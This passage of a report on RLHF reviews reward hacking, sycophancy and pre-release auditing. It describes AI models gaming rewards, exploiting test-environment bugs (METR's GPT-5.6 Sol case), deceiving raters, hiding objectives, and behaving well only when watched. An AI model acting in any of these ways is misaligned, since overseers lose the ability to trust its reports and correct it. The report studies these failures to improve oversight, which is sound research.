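Evaluators face the same difficulty because they also score models automatically. The research organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those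 attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limits. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions in response.

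METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behavior. A future model with a much cleaner record could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

Machine-checked rewards have made some of the problem easier. They produced the most accurate policy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, and closing a known gap in a test is simpler than correcting a bias that thousands of raters share. But developers now have to anticipate the gaps or notice them afterwards, as they did before RLHF.

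### Model judges and written principles

For tasks that no program can grade, developers can have a model judge outputs against written principles, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022 as Constitutional AI. This removes human raters' fatigue and inconsistency, but people still have to write the rules, as Jain and colleagues point out, and the judge has to interpret them as intended. Using several judges may not reveal a misinterpretation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong about whether an answer met written criteria, and a jury of three leading language models gave the same wrong verdict in 82 of them. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the reference label, and some of those labels may be mistaken.

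## Which failures were predicted, and how early

Researchers described the central weakness of RLHF before the method existed. The earliest clear warning came from an argument about how to make machines value human happiness, and people who went on to build RLHF gave several of the later ones.

### The argument about smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a two-step design for a safe superintelligent machine. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the recogniser into more powerful machines as their source of reward. RLHF follows the same two steps, with a reward model instead of the recogniser.

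Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected in a book chapter he circulated as a draft in 2006, asking whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), a mailing-list message, replied that by the time such a machine could be built, a recogniser would read expressions better than people do, so such a picture would not fool it. Hibbard also pointed to his 2004 version of the design, in which the recogniser kept learning from people's agreement while the machine acted. The 2017 RLHF system worked in much the same way, with new comparisons arriving throughout training.

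Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* answered that labelled examples do not settle what a concept means. With three yes-or-no features, there are 8 possible objects and 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Labels on five of the objects leave three undecided, so 8 of the sortings still fit every label. For black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible sortings is 2 to the power of 2^65,536. Which sorting a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others, and that bias may not match what the designers had in mind.

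Yudkowsky also objected that the method could fail even if the machine learned exactly which expressions count as smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the method would seem to work. Once it was powerful, it could force people's faces into permanent smiles. He repeated the point about early success in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), noting that the method would appear to be passing its experimental tests.

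RLHF has since shown milder forms of both problems. Pong agents trained on correct labels learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the true score rose for a while before it fell. But the counting argument has turned out weaker than it looks, because reward models that start from a pretrained language model have a helpful bias. OpenAI's reward models generalized well to the preferences of contractors whose labels were not used in training.

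### Warnings from the people who built RLHF

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its example instead of a superintelligence. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it may shut its eyes or cover the mess with something it can't see through. If the reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. Nobody has time to inspect every office for hours, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy with the result.

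*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also predicted that combining several reward functions, for example by taking the minimum, might make them harder to exploit, but that some bad behaviour could still fool all of them at once. Experiments with ensembles of reward models confirmed both predictions seven years later. The paper also expected that a robot would have no reason to hide mess under the rug if its usual reward were occasionally checked against a reliable measure of approval. That expectation has held up less well in RLHF, where the careful check usually comes from raters too, and a hidden mess can fool them as well.

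Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, also helped write OpenAI's 2017 announcement of RLHF. OpenAI conceded there that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviours "look correct", and reported that policies sometimes learned to trick evaluators, as the robot hand did.

A year later Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the method into a research plan at DeepMind. The plan assumed that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. It listed five challenges:

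- the amount of feedback needed
- behaviour unlike anything in the reward model's training data
- reward hacking
- outcomes too costly to allow even once
- policies that fail to learn what a correct reward asks for

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) called the exploitation of a flawed reward "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". It reproduced an earlier experiment in which an Atari agent trained against a fixed reward model earned ever higher predicted scores while its real game score collapsed. The paper deliberately set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow, which became a practical problem for InstructGPT four years later.

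The next two warnings concerned the world outside the laboratory. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, compared goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, with similar goals that are not, such as helping them find out what is true. He expected trial and error to get much better at achieving the measurable kind, and he did not claim that any of this was new. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compared a human rater to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are "Sycophants", who do whatever keeps the child happy in the short term. She thought that models of this type might lie and cover up bad news, and that punishing them afterwards might only teach them to cover their tracks better. Another type, the "Schemer", behaves well in training to protect a goal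 of its own. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a 2022 position paper, discussed a related worry, "situationally-aware reward hacking" in systems tuned with RLHF.

### How long each failure took to appear

The last column of the table counts from the warning, first to the experiment and then to the public case.

| Failure | First clear warning | First experiment | First public case in a deployed system | Gaps |
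|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error | June 2016, Amodei and colleagues on cheap checks | June 2017, human raters on Qbert | 2024, faults in ChatGPT training answers that raters had called flawless | 1 year, 8 years |
| Sycophancy | September 2021, Cotra | 2022, Perez and colleagues | 2023, tests of five public assistants; April 2025, first withdrawal | 1 year, 2 years (3½ to the withdrawal) |
| Reward-model exploitation | June 2006, Yudkowsky's draft chapter | June 2017, Pong agents | None established | 11 years, still open |
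| Deception of raters | June 2016, Amodei and colleagues on hidden mess | June 2017, robot hand | None established | 1 year, still open |

Deployed models may still have these failures, even though the two cells are empty. Proving reward-model exploitation requires the reward model's scores, which companies keep private. Proving that RLHF taught a product to mislead people requires ruling out pretraining as the cause. Casper and colleagues cite a 2023 press report of a chatbot "gaslighting" its users, but such a report can't establish the cause. Wen and colleagues' contested experiment used models trained for the study, not deployed ones.

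The dates also depend on how closely a warning must match the later failure. If the 2016 remark about whether the user seems happy counts as a warning of sycophancy, the date of that warning moves back five years. A stricter reader could reject even Cotra's warning, because her Sycophants seek approval by any means, including tampering with cameras, while the experiments measured more ordinary behavior, such as agreeing with a user's politics. The discovery of an older text could move any of the dates back further.

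### What the warnings left out

All these writers attributed the problem to the gap between what people approve of and what they want, but none of them estimated the size of that gap. Nobody predicted how weak the raters' preference for agreement would be, how far training could enlarge it, or when any of this would happen.

Some of the people who predicted these failures expected them to appear first in more capable systems. Yudkowsky described a machine that goes wrong when it becomes superintelligent, and Cotra wrote about very powerful models, but a simulated robot hand was already fooling people in 2017. The failures have also been less severe than the examples they gave. Cotra imagined an AI financial adviser that puts its customers into Ponzi schemes and a biotechnology model that secretly releases pathogens so that it can cure them. In April 2025, by contrast, ChatGPT praised a plan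 for a soggy cereal cafe, and users complained within days.

Casper and colleagues partly predicted the product change behind the April update in 2023. They wrote that cost would push companies to take free data from product users, which could bias the model. They also observed that human approval is used both to train a reward model and to evaluate it, so failures in training and evaluation would occur together. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data and its favourable A/B test fit those two remarks closely. They did not foresee that several changes, each of which looked harmless, would combine to produce flattery.

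### The 2023 list, item by item

The paper by Casper and colleagues lists 23 problems and classes 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental. In the table, "observed" means researchers or developers have documented the problem in RLHF or a close relative of it. "Disputed" means the evidence conflicts or the problem's cause is in doubt, and "unscored" means there is too little evidence to decide. No item is marked "not observed", because companies keep most training records private, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence that a problem hasn't occurred.

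| Problem | Type | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding representative raters and getting good feedback | Tractable | Observed | In 2019 researchers agreed with raters on 38% of four-way choices |
| Raters' biases, which models learn to flatter | Tractable | Disputed | Raters favour agreement, but some sycophancy predates RLHF |
| A rater who poisons the data | Tractable | Unscored | Similar attacks worked on instruction tuning |
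| Simple mistakes | Tractable | Observed | McAleese and colleagues' critic, 2024 |
| Raters who see only part of what happened | Tractable | Observed | Robot hand, 2017 |
| Tasks too hard for people to judge | Fundamental | Observed | Raters with AI help missed over half of planted flaws, 2022 |
| Raters whom a model can mislead | Fundamental | Disputed | Wen and colleagues, 2024, and the reanalysis |
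| Training conversations unlike real use | Tractable | Unscored | No direct test |
| Cost against quality of feedback | Fundamental | Observed | Thumbs data in the April 2025 update |
| Detailed against quick feedback | Fundamental | Observed | Raters' scores from 1 to 10 drifted |
| One person's values in a reward function | Fundamental | Unscored | No direct test |
| A whole society's values in one reward function | Fundamental | Unscored | Agreement rates mix error with real differences |
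| Reward models that generalise badly from correct labels | Fundamental | Observed | Pong agents, 2017 |
| Reward hacking | Fundamental | Observed | Gao and colleagues, 2022 |
| Difficulty of evaluating reward models | Tractable | Observed | The April 2025 A/B test |
| Unreliable reinforcement learning | Tractable | Disputed | Weak results on some Atari games in 2017, large-scale success by 2025 |
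| Policies open to attack | Tractable | Observed | Prompts that get round a chatbot's rules, 2023 |
| Poor results in new situations despite correct rewards | Fundamental | Observed | Kenton and colleagues' policy trained on an answer key, 2026 |
| Seeking power | Fundamental | Disputed | Models expressed a wish not to be shut down, which is weak evidence of what they would do |
| Biases from pretraining | Tractable | Disputed | Conflicting tests of sycophancy in base models |
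| Less varied outputs | Tractable | Observed | Narrow range of political views after RLHF, 2023 |
| Reward model and policy distorting each other's data | Tractable | Observed | Wolf and colleagues, 2025 |
| Knowing when to stop training and collect new labels | Tractable | Observed | Gao and colleagues, 2022 |

That makes 14 problems observed, 5 disputed and 4 unscored. The observed share is nearly the same for fundamental problems (6 of 10) and tractable ones (8 of 13), so the label, which concerns the remedy for a problem, is little help in predicting which problems turn up.

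Casper and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between detailed and quick feedback with an example. Raters always recognise that action A is worth 1. They recognise that action B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and judge it to be worth 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B's average rating would be 4. Asking for scores would reveal B's higher average, but people give scores less consistently than they make comparisons.

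### Would a random list have done as well?

Of the 14 out of 23, 11 already had a published case when the list appeared, so including them required knowledge of the field but no foresight. The other three are the use of product users' data, tests that fail along with training, and Wolf and colleagues' finding that later rounds often failed to undo exploitation learned early.

Excluding the 11 known cases, the list has 12 items that were still open in 2023, and 3 of them have clearly come true. If each of the 12 had a 30% chance of coming true no matter who wrote the list, three or more would come true 75% of the time, so the record would be no evidence of foresight. If all five disputed items were eventually confirmed, the total would be 8 of 12, which would happen by luck only about 1% of the time under the same assumption. The 30% is an invented figure and the items are not independent,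 but whether the list showed foresight depends on how the disputes are resolved.

The earlier warnings also include some that have not come true, at least so far.

- Amodei and colleagues feared that learned reward functions would give absurdly high scores to some inputs. Kwa and colleagues' search found none worth exploiting.
- Leike and colleagues thought that stronger agents might produce more surprising behaviour, though they also saw reasons for the opposite. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy was no worse.
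- They also listed the amount of feedback as a possible obstacle. About 40 contractors were enough for InstructGPT.
- They distinguished exploiting a reward from tampering with the process that computes it. No experiment discussed in earlier sections shows a policy tampering with a learned reward model, although GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's test environment, which is not far off.

The most alarming warnings, such as the galaxy of smiling faces or people gradually losing control of their institutions, concern systems much more powerful than the ones in these experiments, so present evidence can't count for or against them. That is a fair criticism of them as forecasts, but it doesn't make them false.

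RLHF also did better than sceptics expected. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. A modest amount of feedback then proved enough to train simulated robots and, later, InstructGPT, whose answers raters preferred to those of a far larger model. One possible reason, which Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018, is that a system that has already learned a lot about the world may need much less teaching about what people want. The InstructGPT result relies on raters' approval, so it can't show whether they were fooled.

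The one-year gaps in the first table call for similar caution. Amodei and Christiano warned of these failures in 2016 and ran the first RLHF experiments in 2017, and John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later worked with Gao on overoptimisation. People who know where a method is likely to fail find the failures sooner. Their experiments show that the mechanisms are real, but give little evidence of how often they operate in products.

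### What RLHF solved

Researchers who accept most of this record still disagree about what RLHF achieved. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends it as a first step. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. But he argues that researchers can't work productively on the harder problems until "basic solutions" exist, and that a working system gives them realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. Later work supports this argument, since Gao and colleagues' curves, AI critics and debate training all depend on methods that RLHF made practical.

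Christiano's critics reply that RLHF covers up problems, because it trains models not to do things that look bad. He answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak raters, and study what happens. Williams and colleagues' experiment partly supports both sides. Safety training raised the model's scores on public tests but left most of the harm in place. The researchers still found the harm, but they had built the situation and knew which users to check.

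Alignment researchers also disagree about how much RLHF helps with outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right goal, as opposed to getting a system to pursue it. In online debates, one participant estimated that RLHF solves 80% of this problem but conceded that it fails where people themselves don't know the right answer. Another thought it made no progress, because RLHF specifies only that people will supply the reward, not what they will reward.

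The 80% has no clear meaning without a list of the goals it is a share of. RLHF is an advance on goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a backflip or a good summary. Comparisons add little when people can't tell whether a system has met the goal, as with a correct answer to a question beyond their knowledge. The solved share therefore shrinks as systems take on work that their raters can't check.

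Critics and defenders of RLHF also use the term for different things. Critics usually mean training on the judgements of unaided people, which Christiano also expected to fail eventually. Defenders include any training on an overseer's judgements, including when AI critics or debate help the overseer. Their case depends on how much that help improves the overseer's judgements, and in Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who read debates still did little better than guessing.

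## Methods for finding the weak point before release

Developers can look for a weak point without having predicted how it will fail. RLHF rests on five assumptions, and for each one some person or program decides, in effect, whether it holds. The search can start from there:

1. List what the reduction assumes.
2. For each assumption, name whoever or whatever makes the judgement now.
3. Design a test whose verdict comes from a different judge.

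Developers are most tempted to skip the last step because the judge they already have is convenient. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 measured whether users liked answers that training had already shaped to please them.

### The procedure applied to RLHF in 2017

DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, which announced the method in 2017, claims that with it "a human can spot and correct any undesired behaviours". Applying the procedure means asking who would notice if the human missed one. For most of the 2017 tasks, somebody could have noticed, because Christiano and colleagues had chosen games and simulated robots that already had a score. The policy was never given the score, so it could serve as an independent check.

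| Assumption | Judge in 2017 | Independent judge available at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Raters can see what matters | The rater, from a clip of one or two seconds | The simulator's record of positions and forces |
| Raters judge correctly | Contractors with a task description of a sentence or two | The true score |
| The reward model predicts judgements on new outputs | Comparisons held back from the same raters | The true score of clips from a later policy |
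| Training does not push the policy to where the model is wrong | The reward model's own score | The true score of the trained policy |
| Those giving feedback want what the designers want | The researchers who wrote the instructions | The true score on standard tasks, nobody on new ones |

The true score would have exposed rater error, as it did on Qbert. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of error-free comparisons generated from the true score, and often only as well as 40% fewer error-free ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. They could have separated these with little extra work by checking every human answer against the true score and by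 generating error-free answers at the contractors' irregular pace. The second test would have shown how much harm the timing did by itself.

Marking the answers would also have tested the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which implies about 50 mistakes in 1,000 obvious pairs. If the mistakes were random, about 25 of them, give or take 3 or 4, would favour the clip with more of some feature unrelated to the score, such as movement. If 40 did, the raters would probably share a bias that more comparisons could not remove.

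The score is also an imperfect check on the raters. In games where points are rare, two short clips often both score zero, so the score can't be used to rank them. In Enduro, checking raters against the score would also have counted some of their credit for progress as mistakes, although that credit trained a better policy than the score did. Someone therefore has to read the disagreements between the raters and the score as well as count them.

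Finding reward-model exploitation takes one extra training run per task. The developer collects all the comparisons at the start, freezes the reward model, continues training and watches the true score. When Christiano and colleagues did this, the Pong agent learned to play endless rallies. They could not have found the problem with their ordinary validation check, which held back about 37% of the comparisons for each of the reward model's three networks, because all the comparisons in that run came from the same early clips.

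Hiding the score from the policy is only useful if the environment doesn't reveal the goal in other ways. The standard versions of the robot tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, which gives the policy some information about the goal. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty, which the policy had to learn about from the comparisons. They also withheld the signals that an Atari game gives when a player loses a life.

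The robot hand deceived raters, but the simulator tracks the positions of the hand and the object, so checking them would have shown that the hand was not touching anything. This check catches only tricks that involve a quantity somebody thought to record. Raters could also miss rare tricks altogether. If one clip in 1,000 shows a harmful habit, raters who compare 700 randomly chosen pairs see 1,400 clips and have a 25% chance of never seeing the habit.

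The procedure would have missed sycophancy. Someone going through the list might have wondered whether raters would reward flattery, since the 2016 warnings already mentioned judging a robot by whether the user seems happy. But they could not have tested this on the 2017 tasks, because a clip of a simulated robot contains no user whose opinion the policy could repeat.

So the procedure finds three of the four failures, but only on tasks with a known score, and the method was meant for tasks without one. Christiano and colleagues rated the backflip clips and judged the result themselves. When OpenAI applied the method to text two years later, no program could determine which summary was better, and most of the independent judges in the table were no longer available. Developers therefore need to go through the list again whenever they apply the method to a new kind of input. InstructGPT's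 customers could state their opinions in their requests, so rechecking the second assumption would have raised the question of whether raters favour answers that agree with those opinions.

### Auditing the comparisons before training

Comparisons and reward-model scores exist before the policy changes, so auditing them is the earliest test available for text. To detect effects of the raters' circumstances, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session, whether they change with the topic, and whether many raters shift together when the instructions change. If the drift disappears once the auditor controls for the topic, the version of the model that wrote the answers and the wording of the instructions, the case for a bias caused by working conditions becomes weaker.

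This test takes almost no computing, but it needs records that developers must keep from the beginning. Timestamps often survive, but rater identities may not, and public data usually don't show what a rater saw earlier in the day or how long they had been working. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual significance threshold, takes about 4,300 independent comparisons from each period. If the raters work in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the value Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use as an illustration, the test needs around 90,000.

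Another form examines what the comparisons would teach a model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability methods, which search for recognisable concepts inside a model, to propose what separates the preferred answers in a dataset from the rejected ones. A developer can then decide which concepts the model may learn and change the data or the reward accordingly. According to the paper, this revealed undesirable signals in existing preference data and reduced unintended learning. The method replaces the rater's overall verdict with a developer's judgement of each concept. But the developer has to recognise a harmful concept from its description, and a preference for a confident tone may look harmless until someone checks whether the confident answers are correct.

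The reward-gap test that Shapira and colleagues ran on sycophancy avoids that problem because they already knew which answers were false, so the reward model's scores could not mislead them. Scoring 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 128,000 runs of the reward model, which use far less compute than training a policy. However, the test covers only questions with known answers and only the behaviour that the auditor thought to measure.

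### Raising the pressure on purpose

Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments suggest a way to test a reward model before it goes into use. The developer optimises against it much harder than planned, and a stronger judge scores the results. Best-of-N sampling makes this practical. Suppose the starting policy writes 1,000 answers to each of 200 prompts and the reward model scores them all. From this one pool, the developer can take the highest-scoring of the first 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,000 answers to each prompt. With one unselected answer per prompt added for comparison, experts have at most 1,200 answers to read, which takes about 200 hours at ten minutes each. If the experts' ratings improve up to 64 draws and then get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising, the developer has found roughly where the reward model stops being reliable.

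Percentages based on 200 prompts have a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the test would reveal a collapse but might miss a slow decline. It also doesn't fully reproduce the effects of training, because reinforcement learning can reach answers that the starting policy would almost never write. A fuller test would be to train a policy well past the planned stopping point and have the experts read answers saved along the way, but this requires an extra training run. A stronger judge that shares the raters' weakness, such as a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, would miss the problem.

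### Trials that experts check

Reading 1,200 answers is feasible if experts exist and have the time. RLHF normally relies on people who know less than experts, and Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposes a method called sandwiching to find out how far such people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which the model is potentially better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, using whatever tools and methods they can devise, with the aim of matching the more capable group's judgements. In a reply under the post, Cotra agreed that the experts should stay out of training entirely and that the model should receive none of their data. Otherwise the model could learn from the experts, and researchers would learn nothing about supervision from the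 trial.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) divides such a project into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they believe that it does the task reliably. In the outer loop, the experts check the result, and the researchers use their findings to improve the method. The project succeeds when the non-experts get correct results on the first attempt, without help from the experts, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

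Their own trial was a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. The other used long stories from QuALITY, the dataset in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and gave participants five minutes for each question. Another commenter on Cotra's post had suggested creating non-experts by giving capable people too little time. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 alone.

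| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On MMLU, the vote closed about half the gap between the model's best result and the estimated expert score, and on QuALITY it closed about 70%. The MMLU expert score is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do. The 78% is based on 100 questions, so its standard error is about 4 points.

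People learned to be wary of the model and found useful ways to check its answers. They asked about each answer choice separately, resetting the conversation between questions to see whether the model contradicted itself, and they asked for quotations they could look up in the story. They also noticed that it sometimes went along with their misunderstandings, so a trial like this can reveal sycophancy even if it wasn't designed to measure it.

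But participants still accepted confident falsehoods. The vote was wrong on about 16 of the 84 MMLU questions where it reached the highest possible confidence, and on about 11 of 89 such questions in QuALITY. With the model, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

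The design probably made the method look better than it is. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could tell which of their tactics worked, which real supervisors can't do this way. However, they improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the assisted questions, which suggests that the feedback taught them little. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group for scoring too high alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The trial needed people who knew less than the model, but the exclusions made it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Recchia and colleagues later questioned the gains from this 2022 experiment.

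A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that such trials would find a solution at all. Business owners who know no law and lawyers who don't know what the owners want have faced the same problem for centuries, the commenter argued, and an owner who knows the law would usually still get a better contract. The comparison is a good one, but a trial can be useful without closing the whole gap. A developer deciding whether to trust its raters mainly needs to know how large the remaining gap is.

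These trials mainly take up expert time, and a realistic one would also train a model on the non-experts' judgements, which Bowman and colleagues did not do. Their multiple-choice questions also had unambiguous answers, unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. A tougher trial would have the model argue for wrong answers, as one side does in a debate. Bowman and colleagues recommend debate partly because even a normally helpful model misleads people capably when assigned a wrong answer to defend.

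### Blind audits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a fault that a model already had, which is a separate question from whether raters judge well. They planted the fault by teaching a model about supposed biases in reward models, for example that a recipe scores higher if it includes chocolate, and then training it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

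Three teams found the hidden objective by searching the training data, trying prompts designed to expose it, and examining the model's internal features. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it. One team is too few to prove that access made the difference, but the result is a reason to let auditors see a model's weights and training data.

In a blind audit, the people who planted a fault in a model judge whether the auditors find it. They know the right answer for certain, but they are testing the auditors, not the model that a developer plans to release. The audit requires training a faulty model and takes the time of several skilled teams. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. This concern seems serious, because Wen and colleagues' probe worked on a planted trigger but not on their own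 RLHF-trained model.

### Staged release

Some faults appear only when many people use a model for their own purposes. In a staged release, the developer first gives a new version to a few users, scores a random sample of their conversations for unwanted behaviour, and compares them with conversations from the old version. The developer expands the release only if the rate of unwanted behaviour stays below a limit chosen in advance. OpenAI already released updates in stages in April 2025, but it measured approval rather than unwanted behaviour.

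The sample has to be large, since detecting a rise in sycophantic answers from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 conversations with each version. Harm that falls on a few people is harder to detect. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to mislead the 2% of users who rewarded it and treated everyone else well. If such a model gave harmful advice in half of its conversations with those vulnerable users, the overall rate would be 1%. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 37% chance of containing no harmful advice, while 100 conversations with vulnerable users would contain about 50 examples. The developer therefore needs some idea of who is at risk, and may have to collect sensitive information about users to find out.

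Staged release can also reveal a problem without revealing its cause. OpenAI's updates often combine many small adjustments to training that it has tested separately. Ten adjustments have 1,024 combinations, far too many to train. Removing one adjustment at a time from the combined version takes only ten extra runs, and it would catch the kind of interaction OpenAI suspects in the April update.

OpenAI's plan to let volunteers try some models early gives it reports from people who agreed to take part, although they may not resemble ordinary users. In other staged releases, the first users to encounter a fault bear the consequences.

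### How often the predictions held

The audits and simulations above are useful as warnings only if their predictions come true, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Shapira and colleagues' results are the most encouraging. The sign of the reward gap predicted the direction of change under best-of-N for both groups of prompts, and the researchers report that reward gaps led to changes in behaviour in every configuration they considered. But they give trends for groups, not the share of individual prompts for which the prediction was right.

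The group trend and the rate for individual prompts could differ a lot. Suppose a group of 100 prompts has a positive gap, and selection raises the number of sycophantic answers from 40 to 60. Perhaps 20 prompts changed from a correction to agreement and no others changed, so every change fit the prediction. Or perhaps 50 changed that way and 30 changed the other way, so only 62.5% of the changes fit it. The group trend is enough for a developer who wants to know whether training will do harm overall, but one who wants to filter out dangerous prompts needs to know how often the prediction holds for individual prompts.

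Simulated deployment has produced at least one unclear result. With simulated users, OpenAI measured a 6.6-point fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptable replies about self-harm, but it could not confirm the fall with real users. The simulation may have been wrong, or the test with real users may not have been sensitive enough. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned self-harm, the decline would add only 66 bad replies per million conversations. OpenAI's newer method of replaying recent real conversations should come closer to ordinary use, but the replayed users can't react to what the new model writes.

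### What testing before release can't settle

A test needs a judge who is better at the task than the one being tested, and such judges become scarcer as models improve. Cotra considers the case where a model is better than everyone at a task with no clear measure of success, such as picking stocks. She argues that a supervision method that has worked in several fields, and for people at several skill levels, has a good chance of still working when the model is slightly better than the best experts, though she is very unsure how anyone would check. The argument is reasonable when the model is only slightly ahead, but it weakens as the gap grows, and the trial results would not show where it stops being true.

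Small trials can mislead even about present models, as Chandna and colleagues found when they reran Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment with the full stories. Their corrected run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, which strained an academic budget. Tests this expensive often go unrepeated, so a mistake in their design can stand for years. The 2022 trial provides little evidence about a model that knows far more than the person supervising it, because its model and its MMLU participants were equally accurate when working alone and each had plenty to contribute.

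A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Cotra discusses a model that behaves well during training because it knows its overseers are watching, then does harm once it is out of their reach. She concedes that her proposed trials were not designed to find this. She expects milder versions to appear first, in models too weak to do catastrophic harm, where researchers could study them. But if researchers failed to notice a mild version, the model would appear to have passed.
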